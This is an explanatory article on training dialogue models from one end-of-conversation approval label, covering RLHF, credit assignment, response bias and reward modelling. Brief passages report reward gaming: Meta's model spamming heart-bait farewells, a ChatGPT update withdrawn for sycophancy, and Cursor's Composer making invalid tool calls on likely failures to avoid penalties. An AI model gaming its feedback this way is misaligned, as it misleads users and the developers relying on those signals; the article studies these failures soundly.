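# Training dialogue models from one approval label at the end of a conversation

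## Conversations as sequences of decisions

Developers can train a language model on people's opinions of its output, which they usually collect one reply at a time. They could instead ask the person once, after the conversation has ended, whether they approve of the whole of it, and use the answer as the reward for everything the model wrote. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) sketched this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* as a variant of standard training that "one could imagine". The answer is an approval label, y = 1 for a thumbs-up and y = 0 for a thumbs-down. Final feedback means one such label for the whole conversation, given after the last turn. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.

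### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For simple tasks, a rule can supply the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write such a rule for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. In the basic procedure, which Lambert divides into three steps, developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

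*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the usual reference for this recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt a contractor saw between four and nine candidate replies and ranked them, and every ranking broke down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model r takes a prompt s and a reply a and outputs one number. Its training makes the following quantity small, averaged over the pairs:

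−log σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a⁺ is the reply the contractor preferred and a⁻ is the other one. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted chance of 1/2 of being preferred, while a reply that scores 2 points higher than the other has a predicted chance of about 0.88. The contractors who produced the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so even a judgement about a single reply is noisy.

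The last step needs no further human labels. OpenAI took 31,000 prompts, let the model answer them, and adjusted it to raise

r(s, a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

on average, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model now gives to reply a, π₀(a | s) is the probability before this stage began, and β is a constant. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and an optimiser with a free hand can find text that scores well without being good. Lambert, whose book reached a new edition in September 2026, describes RLHF as one component of today's post-training. The other components are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

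### States, replies and values

Each episode in InstructGPT's training ends after one reply. The environment presents a prompt, the model answers, and the reward model scores the answer. In a real conversation, the reply also affects what happens next. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a clarifying question may bring out unstated constraints, and a tutor's hint may change what the student writes next.

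The standard mathematical description of such a process is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with no other memory of the past. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, fit conversations into this form by making the state at turn t the full history up to that point:

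sₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's message at turn t and aₜ is the model's reply, which counts as a single action. The policy is the model seen as a rule π(a | s) that gives every possible reply a probability, given the history. After the reply, the user sends a new message with probability P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the new state is the old one with the reply and the message added at the end.

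The state holds everything that anyone has written, so no text is lost between turns unless the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in. The developer then has to shorten or summarise the history. The state also leaves out the user's goals, knowledge and moods, which never appear in the text. Li, Shen and colleagues represent these by a hidden state behind the messages. In the simpler description, without a hidden state, P averages over all the users who could have produced the same history.

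The complete record of a conversation with H turns is a trajectory, τ = (x₁, a₁, …, x_H, a_H). Its probability is a product in which the two parties alternate:

P(x₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(x₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H)

Training changes only the π factors, and the P factors depend on the user. In one-reply training, a model can generate any number of replies to a stored prompt on its own. But, as Jiang and colleagues stress, it cannot produce a trajectory alone, because a user has to write x₂. Real users are rarely available during training, and a convincing simulated user is hard to build.

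If each turn t brings a reward rₜ, the return from turn t is the sum of what is still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes distant rewards count for less. An approval label y is a terminal reward, meaning that the reward is zero at every turn until the conversation ends, and then it is y. With γ = 1, the return from every turn is y, whether the turn helped, did harm or made no difference.

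What does differ from turn to turn is the expected return. The value of a state is the final reward to expect from there on if the current policy continues:

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s ]

Because y is either 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, this expectation is a probability, namely the chance that the user will approve in the end. Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the model has given reply a in state s. The advantage of a reply is the difference between the two:

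Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the reply raises the chance of approval above what the policy achieves on average from that state.

### A two-turn example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user writes that their laptop has become slow. At turn 1, the assistant either asks a clarifying question (C), such as when the trouble started, or immediately gives general advice (A). The user responds. At turn 2, the assistant answers thoroughly (T) or briefly (B), the conversation ends, and the user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For simplicity, the user's messages depend only on the assistant's choices.

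| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Path | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Thorough answer | CT | 0.8 |
| Clarifying question | Brief answer | CB | 0.6 |
| Immediate answer | Thorough answer | AT | 0.5 |
| Immediate answer | Brief answer | AB | 0.3 |

The starting policy picks each option with probability 1/2, and the choice at turn 2 does not depend on the one at turn 1. Each path therefore comes up a quarter of the time, and the value at the start is

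V(start) = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.55

Once the assistant has asked its question, only CT and CB remain possible, and after an immediate answer only AT and AB:

V(after C) = (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7

V(after A) = (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4

The clarifying question thus has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.55 = +0.15, and the immediate answer an advantage of −0.15. These figures hold only for the starting policy, because a reply is worth more when the model can make good use of it later. If the assistant always answered thoroughly at turn 2, the value after C would be 0.8 and the value after A would be 0.5, even though turn 1 would be unchanged.

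People who train a model see only individual conversations, each labeled 1 or 0, rather than this table. A CT conversation will end in a thumbs-down one time in five.

### When the person judges

The laptop conversation gives a person several possible moments to pass judgement, and the moment affects what the judgement can cover.

Chat products already collect feedback on individual replies as they arrive. Carroll and colleagues mention the thumbs in ChatGPT's interface, and early versions of Claude in which the user had to choose between two replies to continue. This feedback is useful for training because a two-turn conversation yields two labels, each attached to a particular reply. But a user who came with a slow laptop and got a clarifying question back has not been helped yet. They might understandably give the question a thumbs-down, which would count against the better of the two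 openings.

In standard RLHF, a person compares candidate replies to a fixed history. A contractor reads the user's first message and sees the question and the general advice side by side, but neither conversation continues. The value of asking the question depends on the user's response, which the contractor never sees. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use almost the same case. A chatbot should normally answer directly, but asking for details may be better when it knows too little, and a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their other example is a seller whose opening price looks far too high until it turns out to be part of a successful negotiation. If contractors favoured immediate answers, training could drive the assistant to choose A every time. With turn 2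 unchanged, the chance of approval would then fall from 0.55 to 0.4 while the reward model's scores rose.

Lang and colleagues argue from examples, which don't show how often human raters make this mistake. For their teaching experiments, they generated dialogues by prompting Gemini, Google's language model, and used a written definition of effective learning as the standard of judgement. A good contractor may well recognise a sensible question, but judging a reply becomes harder the later its consequences appear.

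With final feedback, the user judges after seeing all of CT: the question, their own response to it, and the thorough answer that response made possible. The label can therefore reflect how the question turned out, but it doesn't show which turns were good. A thumbs-up on CT is equally compatible with a good question and a mediocre answer, or the reverse. Working out how much each turn contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

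Other signals also arrive only at the end of a conversation. Lang and colleagues have the judge compare two complete conversations that share an opening, and Jiang and colleagues consider outcomes such as a purchase or a resolved support case. Both signals raise the same credit-assignment problem, but neither gives the same information as one user's approval of one conversation.

### The end of a reply and the end of a conversation

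In standard RLHF, the reward "at the end" of a sequence comes at the end of a single reply, although the phrase can be misread as meaning the end of a conversation. The reward model scores the reply once it is complete, and the episode ends. The prompt may include earlier turns, but they serve only as context, and training on the last reply alone does not make the earlier replies into decisions. Lambert describes the difference in terms of transitions, noting that in standard RLHF a reply does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. With final feedback, a reply helps determine the next message, and the reward comes only when the conversation ends.

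Part of the confusion comes from what counts as one step. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a developer can treat either each token or each reply as an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains how this choice changes the problem. If each reply is an action, a one-reply task is a contextual bandit, a problem with a single decision and an immediate reward, and only a conversation of several turns is a full MDP. If each token is an action, even a one-reply task has hundreds of steps, with a reward after the last. Carroll and colleagues accordingly classify the same RLHF procedure in two ways. It resembles training on a judgement made at the end of a long process if the steps are tokens, but it is myopic if the steps are turns, because it optimises only the next reply. They concede that the token version is somewhat artificial, since it assumes that the annotator's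 view changes with every token.

The policy, the trajectories and the chance of approval are the same whether a step is a reply or a token, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But anything defined per step, such as the discount factor, changes its meaning. In a conversation of five turns with 200 tokens in each reply, a discount factor of 0.99 per turn gives the final label a weight of 0.99⁴, about 0.96, at the first turn. Applied per token, the same factor gives the label a weight of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, about 0.00004, at the first token. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1, which removes this problem.

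Whether steps are tokens or turns also determines what is assigned an advantage. In the laptop example, the clarifying question as a whole has an advantage of +0.15. If its first token already reveals that a question is coming, then with tokens as steps, that token has an advantage of +0.15 and the rest have zero. The total is the same as long as the values are exact. In practice a second model, the critic, has to estimate them, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this is harder with tokens. Within a reply, the state grows by one predictable token at a time, but between replies it grows by a whole block of text from outside. They say a critic that has to fit both kinds of change tends towards averaged and less accurate values. With turns as steps, every state is a history that ends in a user message, and every action is a complete reply. Their experiments use a simulated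 web shop and a box-pushing puzzle, so the case for ordinary conversation rests more on the argument than on those results.

Some papers use both levels. *ArCHer* (2024) describes a conversation as an MDP of utterances in which each utterance contains a smaller MDP of tokens. The upper level covers what to say at each turn, and the lower level covers how to word it. *ATPO* (2026) uses the same two-level description for medical dialogues, where the upper-level action is the assistant's whole response to a user's query.

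## What an approval label at the end of a conversation records

In its strict form, an approval label comes from the user who took part in the conversation. The user can only approve or disapprove of the whole conversation and cannot give reasons.

Few of the labels developers have collected fit this description exactly. Sometimes the label comes from someone who read the conversation later, and often the scale runs from 1 to 5. Developers also seldom ask whether the user approves. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone system on answers to the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon connected its customers to chatbots from university teams,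 the closing question was how the user felt about speaking with the chatbot again. Someone who got a phone number after a tedious call could honestly answer that they found the information and that they never want to speak with the system again.

A five-point score needs a cut-off before it can serve as y = 1 or y = 0. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, counted Alexa Prize scores of 4 and 5 as positive and scores of 1 and 2 as negative. They left out the 3s because they couldn't tell whether a 3 was positive or negative.

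### Signals that resemble approval

Checking task success requires a written goal. Su and colleagues describe a paid user whose task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user asked only for the number, said goodbye and reported success, but a check against the task recorded a failure because the address never came up. The paid user had overlooked part of the assignment, but a real user may not want the address, in which case their own report is the better measure. The developer would also have no written task to check a real user's report against.

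Continued use is easier to record than approval because users don't have to answer a question. But in Shalyminov and colleagues' data, the correlation between a conversation's rating and its length was only 0.11. Reactions to single replies are somewhat related to return visits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, and checked which new users were still active in their second week. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active, and the same difference in thumbs-up reactions with 5% higher odds. This may be because enthusiastic users both react more and return more. Approval also doesn't always lead to continued use, since a user whose laptop is fast again has good reason to approve but no longer needs help.

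It can also be hard to tell whether a heart rates the last reply or the whole conversation. Han and colleagues observed that users often leave a heart to end a chat warmly. The heart is then attached to a goodbye, even if the user is thanking the model for an answer five turns earlier.

A user with one conversation has no other to compare it with, unlike someone who states a preference between two. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) measured how much the evaluation method affects the result. Crowdworkers chatted with four related chatbots, and each side sent six messages. The table shows how often each method favoured BlenderBot3B over one of the others when the question was which one people would prefer to talk to.

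| What set BlenderBot3B apart | Choice between two replies at every turn | Choice between two complete conversations | Final rating of one conversation, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| More parameters (2.7 billion against 90 million) | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Additional training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 71% |

Readers who saw two conversations side by side strongly preferred the longer replies. Users who rated one conversation at a time showed only a slight preference, presumably because they didn't know that the replies could have been shorter. The final ratings did reflect the small difference between the larger and smaller models. These rankings of methods are tentative because they come from three pairs of models and sometimes fewer than 60 final ratings.

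A single rating also depends on the user's own standard. Smith and colleagues found that scores varied a good deal from one collection day to another, perhaps because the pool of workers changed. They also found that final ratings were less repeatable than the other measures.

### From telephone systems to chat products

Su and colleagues trained a telephone system that gave information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, and they trained it during calls with paid users. A dialogue earned 20 points if it counted as successful and 0 if it didn't, minus one point for every turn. The label covered the whole conversation, and apart from the small penalty per turn, the reward came only at the end.

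Different versions of the system used different definitions of success. One accepted every user's answer. Another kept only the dialogues in which the answer agreed with a check against the assigned task, and it needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. A third predicted the user's answer with a model that allowed for noise, and asked the user only when the prediction was uncertain, about 150 times in 850 dialogues. Between dialogues 500 and 850, users reported success in 90.9% of its conversations, against 87.1% for the version that accepted every answer. Su and colleagues attribute the gap to unreliable feedback from paid users, who forgot parts of their tasks and answered carelessly. However, this comparison again measures success by the user's answer, so it shows more approval but not necessarily more completed tasks.

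*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes an Alexa Prize entry whose developers trained it on customers' scores. The system chose each reply from candidates produced by simpler programs, and the developers used the score for the whole conversation to improve that choice. From 4,340 scored conversations, they built a reward model that predicted the final score from the history and reply at a given turn. The model was barely better than always guessing the average, with a mean squared error of 0.96 instead of 0.99. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the real scores. The developers attribute the weak result to the small amount of data and the many other influences on a score, including speech recognition errors, the user's mood and expectations, and whether the speaker was a child. *Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the competition, reports a rank correlation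 of 0.352 for a model trained on 60,000 conversations. That model used different inputs, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation, and even 0.352 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Shalyminov and colleagues trained a similar reply selector by copying each conversation's score to every turn in it. They tested how often the selector preferred replies that users had praised to randomly chosen ones. With 500,000 training examples, it did so 84.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% when they replaced the scores with the length of the conversation. Because even unscored conversations have a length, they could then add more training data, which raised the length-based selector's result to 87%. The test may slightly overstate that selector's accuracy, because long conversations contain more praise.

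Among today's chat products, Meta AI has the best-documented training on user reactions, and its label applies to a single reply rather than a whole conversation. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of the model's messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million replies, each with up to ten turns of history, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train versions of Llama, Meta's language model. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a more moderate version received 9.7% more. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. Too much optimisation also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which is consistent with people often giving hearts when they leave. OpenAI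 likewise used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the 2025 ChatGPT update that it withdrew for sycophancy.

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on what users do after the model has acted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can turn these responses into a new version of the model in about five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The signals concern edits and messages rather than whole sessions. In the laptop example, immediate thumbs would have undervalued a clarifying question, whereas Composer's reward overvalued such questions. The model learned to ask them instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, and Cursor had to change the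 reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, since users will then judge a complete outcome.

In its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic may ask users to rate a whole session with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey stores only the rating, and the company cannot use the responses to train its models. For commercial products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons. Meta and Cursor describe training on reactions to parts of a conversation, but none of the three companies describes training a language model on users' verdicts on whole conversations.

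### The weight of the last turns

A final rating can give some turns more weight than others, so developers can't treat it as interchangeable with turn ratings. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers rate every reply during a conversation and then the conversation as a whole. In a regression of the final rating on the turn ratings, later turns had larger coefficients. Smith and colleagues interpreted this as a possible recency bias, meaning that people remember the latest turns best.

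*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) also found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. A dialogue with an irrelevant reply could still be satisfactory, since 43% of irrelevant replies were in satisfactory dialogues, compared with 96% of relevant ones.

In a conversation with a purpose, the last turn may deserve extra weight because it is often where the user learns whether the problem is solved. The conversations in Smith and colleagues' study were small talk that stopped after a fixed number of messages. Nothing was solved at the end, so memory is a more likely explanation for the extra weight there.

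Psychological research outside dialogue has found both a recency effect and a primacy effect, in which early impressions dominate. Smith and colleagues note that recency is stronger when people judge without delay, as users do when they are asked right after the last turn. Studies of pain and other experiences outside dialogue have also found a peak-end effect, in which people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its ending. A regression on the position of turns cannot detect a peak, because the worst turn may come anywhere. The developers of the 2017 Alexa Prize chatbot suggested, as an explanation for noisy scores, that a single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an excellent conversation, but they did not test this.

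### Users and later readers

A developer who can't get enough answers from users could pay other people to read the conversations and label them, but these readers don't judge quite the same thing as users. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark each reply in 687 spoken conversations as acceptable or not and then rate the conversation. The average of the marks corresponded reasonably well to the annotators' overall ratings, but not to the users' own ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators can reread a conversation, whereas a user who has only heard it may forget parts. The annotators' own consistency may also explain some of the match between their marks and their overall ratings.

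Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, compared users and readers more closely. They collected 1,131 Chinese dialogues in which 51 users looked for information they really wanted, while other people played the search system. Both the users and groups of three readers rated the dialogues on a five-grade scale. The readers' initial agreement on whole conversations, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was −0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was over whether to choose "satisfied" or "highly satisfied". When those two grades were merged into one category and the other three into another, kappa rose to 0.17 for whole conversations and 0.28 for single turns. Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree, if most ratings fall in the same few grades. In more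 than 85% of cases, at least two readers had chosen the same grade and the third was at most one grade away.

The two-category version is close to an approval label. When all three readers agreed, the user shared their verdict in 91% of conversations. When they split two against one, the user sided with the lone reader 36% of the time, so a majority vote would often have given the wrong label. Discussion among the readers raised their kappa to 0.96, which makes the labels consistent, but they could still differ from what the user thought.

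Annotators seem to agree less with each other and with users when they judge more of a conversation. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), three annotators rated individual responses by Alexa, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.76 with users' ratings. When they rated the interaction so far, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36. Only eight users took part, and many of their requests were simple one-turn commands. Experts may also disagree with users. An expert who rated 100 Alexa Prize conversations for *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) differed so much from the users that the study could draw no firm conclusion about which qualities matter to users.

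Whether such differences are noise depends on what the label is for. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) describes a three-stage procedure for removing noise from users' final scores before training an automatic evaluator. That makes sense if the aim is to measure a chatbot's quality, but a label meant to record whether this user approved should include the effect of a bad mood.

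### Who answers

Most users give no label, and those who do may not be typical. In an invented example, 1,000 users finish a conversation and 600 of them are satisfied. Of the satisfied users, 10% answer the question at the end, compared with 5% of the dissatisfied users.

| | Users | Share who answer | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 10% | 60 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 5% | 20 thumbs-down |

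The developer sees 80 labels, of which 60 are positive, and concludes that 75% of users approve. The true figure is 60%. In general, if p is the true share of satisfied users, and r₁ and r₀ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

observed approval = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

Ten times as many conversations would give 800 labels but the same 75% approval, because the bias depends only on the ratio of r₁ to r₀. If dissatisfied users answered twice as often as satisfied ones instead, observed approval would be 43%. We can't tell from the labels alone which case applies, because they don't include the opinions of users who didn't answer.

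Shalyminov and colleagues report that fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 Alexa Prize received a score, even though the system asked for one. The developers of the chatbot with 4,340 scored conversations discarded the unscored ones, which they acknowledge introduced a significant bias. They suspected that many users who gave no score had found the system very poor or had not found a function they expected, such as games. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which doctors never learn how some of the patients fared.

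Han and colleagues instead counted every reply without a heart as a 0. Applied to the 1,000 invented conversations, their rule would give 60 ones and 940 zeros, and 540 of the zeros would come from satisfied users. A reward model can still learn from such data which replies attract hearts, but its scores then combine how satisfied people are with how inclined they are to react. In their study, hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

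The worst case for training is when the model's replies affect which users respond. If the ratio of r₁ to r₀ stays the same, observed approval still ranks two versions of a model correctly. But suppose a new version satisfies only 550 of the 1,000 users and says goodbye so disarmingly that only 2% of the dissatisfied ones leave a label. The developer receives 55 positive labels and 9 negative ones, so observed approval rises from 75% to 86% even though satisfaction has fallen.

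A different kind of missing data caused a similar problem at Cursor. The developers at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a faulty request to read a file or run a command). Those examples could never bring a negative reward, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

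### Conversations that stop early or never end

Some users leave before anyone can ask them for a label. In the laptop example, the chance of approval under the starting policy was 70% after a clarifying question and 40% after an immediate answer. Suppose half of the users who get the question close the window without replying, and nobody leaves after an immediate answer. If the developer drops the unfinished conversations, the question still appears to lead to approval 70% of the time. If every user who left was dissatisfied, the true figure is 35%, and the immediate answer is the better opening.

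Counting every departure as a thumbs-down can mislabel conversations that helped the user. For example, a question about when a problem started may remind someone of an update they installed yesterday, and they leave to fix the problem. Other users leave because they never meant to start a conversation. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes a later Alexa Prize chatbot, notes that users often opened the service by accident, producing many conversations of only one or two turns. Shalyminov and colleagues removed conversations of fewer than three turns for this reason, but this filter also removes conversations that users left because the first reply was bad.

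To label a whole conversation, the developer has to know where it ends. A phone call ends when someone hangs up, and Chu and colleagues gave their users a button for ending the dialogue. But a chat window can stay open for weeks, so the developer has to choose a rule, such as an hour of silence or a change of topic. The rule determines which replies share a label. A user might fix a laptop, ask for a recipe in the same window and come back the next day with a question about taxes. If all three topics count as one conversation, a thumbs-down for the tax advice also counts against the clarifying question about the laptop.

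A conversation can also end clearly before the user knows whether the advice worked. Someone may thank the assistant, approve the conversation, then restart the laptop and find it as slow as before. The label remains y = 1 unless the developer asks again.

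## The label as a reward on the final state

Reinforcement learning attaches rewards to states and actions, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up is judging a whole conversation. The state after the last reply contains the whole conversation, so a label on the conversation is also a label on that state.

### From approval to a terminal reward

Suppose a developer wants the policy under which users approve most often. The quantity to maximise is the expected label, E[y]. To turn it into a reward, the developer can group the outcomes by transcript. Many different people could have had exactly the same conversation τ, and some share of them would approve:

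ρ(τ) = P(y = 1 | τ)

The expected label is the average of ρ over all the conversations the policy might produce:

E[y] = Σ P(τ) · ρ(τ), summed over all τ

Since the final state is τ itself, ρ is a function of a state, as a reward should be. The developer can therefore pay

rₜ = 0 at every turn before the last, and r_H = P(y = 1 | final history)

Without discounting, the return of a conversation is ρ(τ), and the expected return is E[y]. In the laptop example, the clarifying question gets a reward of 0 and a thorough answer after it gets 0.8. If the developer uses the raw label as the reward instead, about four in five such conversations get 1 and the rest get 0. The average is the same, but the individual rewards are noisier.

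*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem this way, giving each episode one binary label and defining a policy's value as its expected label. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does the same for comparisons, where the judge gives a preference between two final states.

A reward has to stay the same while the policy changes. It isn't obvious that ρ does, since it averages over users with different tastes and moods. Let u stand for everything about the user that the text doesn't show. Given a transcript, the probability of u is proportional to

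P(u) · P(x₁ | u) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(x₂ | s₁, a₁, u) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The model receives only the text, so the π factors are the same for every u and cancel out. A given transcript therefore comes from the same mix of users under every policy, and ρ stays fixed as long as the population of users does. The argument fails if the model also receives a stored profile of the user, unless the developer counts the profile as part of the state. It still holds if the user's standards change during the conversation, because ρ describes only the verdict at the end.

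### When the state leaves something out

A state can be shorter than the full transcript. For tasks where a model calls a series of software tools, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* defines the state as the user's request and a summary of the results so far. In a long chat, this kind of summary can omit something the user remembers.

If the shortened history of the laptop conversation keeps the user's first message and the last reply, but not the assistant's first move, the paths CT and AT end in the same state, although users approve of them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. A reward model that receives only this history can at best predict their average, which is 0.65 under the starting policy. For the two paths with a brief answer, the average is 0.45. The expected reward is therefore 0.55 whatever the assistant does at turn 1, so the advantage of the clarifying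 question drops from +0.15 to zero.

The averages also depend on the policy. If the assistant learns to ask the question nine times out of ten, the state with the thorough answer has an average of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, but a reward model fitted earlier still gives it 0.65. The shortened state leaves out one of the assistant's own choices, so the π factors no longer cancel.

Training on users' actual labels avoids these two errors, because the user still remembers the question. But if the assistant works from the summary, it can't adapt its replies to what the summary omits.

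### Final state, last reply or sum of turns

A reward "at the end of the conversation" could be a label on the final state, a score for the last reply, or the sum of scores for all the turns. These three rewards can favour different behaviour. Suppose users who rate each reply as it arrives give general advice and a thorough answer a 1 each, but a clarifying question a 0. These ratings are invented, like the approval probabilities.

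| Path | Label on the final state (expected) | Score for the last reply | Sum of turn ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then thorough answer (CT) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Advice, then thorough answer (AT) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The label favours the question, the sum favours immediate advice, and the score for the last reply is the same for both.

The label and the last-reply score are easy to confuse because a reward model may receive the same text for both. *SDiaReward* (2026), a reward model for spoken dialogue, scores a candidate final turn given the whole conversation before it. The meaning of such a score depends on the training data. If every comparison is between two replies to the same history z, as in standard RLHF, adding any number f(z) to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons carry no information about whether the history went well. A model trained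 on them could correctly prefer thorough answers after either opening and still score AT above CT. If a developer then used its score as the reward for the whole conversation, the assistant could learn to skip the question.

The sum of turn scores doesn't depend on when the model receives them. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, distinguish a terminal reward for the outcome, a delayed reward that combines the outcome and all intermediate rewards at the end, and rewards given turn by turn. The delayed and turn-by-turn versions have the same return. An approval label arrives at the same time as a delayed reward, but it isn't necessarily a sum of turn scores.

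Two reward schemes with the same return can differ in how well a model learns from them. Wei and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia at turn 1 and answer a trivia question at turn 2. It gave the exact answer 33% of the time when the full reward came at the end and 50% when each turn was rewarded separately. With the outcome reward alone, it stopped using the search tool successfully and scored zero. This last comparison also changes the objective, because the outcome reward gives no credit for a successful search.

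*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a model tries to calm a simulated user, separates the two kinds of reward. It converts the dialogue's final state into an outcome reward between −1 and 1, and uses only this reward for evaluation. During training, it also rewards each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage, however the dialogue ends.

### Fitting a reward model to whole conversations

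Since users label only some conversations, a developer may want a model that predicts the label for the rest. A conversation-level reward model takes a complete transcript and outputs a score f(τ), which the sigmoid function σ turns into a predicted probability of approval, p = σ(f(τ)). The usual way to fit it is to minimise the cross-entropy, averaged over the labeled conversations:

−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

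For a thumbs-up, only the first term counts, and the loss falls as p approaches 1. For a thumbs-down, only the second term counts, and the loss falls as p approaches 0. If the true chance of approval is q, the expected loss is −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. For a CT conversation, where q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.50 for a prediction of 0.8, 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5, and 0.93 for an overconfident prediction of 0.99. Training with cross-entropy therefore moves the model's prediction towards ρ(τ), even though every label is 0 or 1.

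This works only if the model can generalise, because almost no transcript occurs twice. Chatterji and colleagues assume a known list of numerical features for each trajectory and learn one weight per feature, with a penalty on large weights. For free text, a developer would more likely adapt a language model, which can fit accidental patterns far more easily.

Recent work on multi-turn reward models mostly uses preferences between conversations instead of approval labels. The loss then depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A model trained this way can rank conversations, but its scores don't give the probability of approval. When a model is trained on approval labels, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of approval.

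Standard preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. To get pairs that differ throughout, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, took the beginnings of existing conversations and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro continue each one twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant answered the user normally in one continuation, while in the other it had to write a good answer to a slightly different question at every turn. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the resulting 31,000 synthetic pairs and about 73,000 pairs from an existing dataset.

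They tested the reward model by using it to pick an assistant's replies in 1,000 simulated three-turn conversations, from two, four or eight candidates per turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared these conversations with ones where the replies were picked by a reward model trained without the synthetic pairs. It preferred the new model's conversations for both sets of opening prompts, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. On RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

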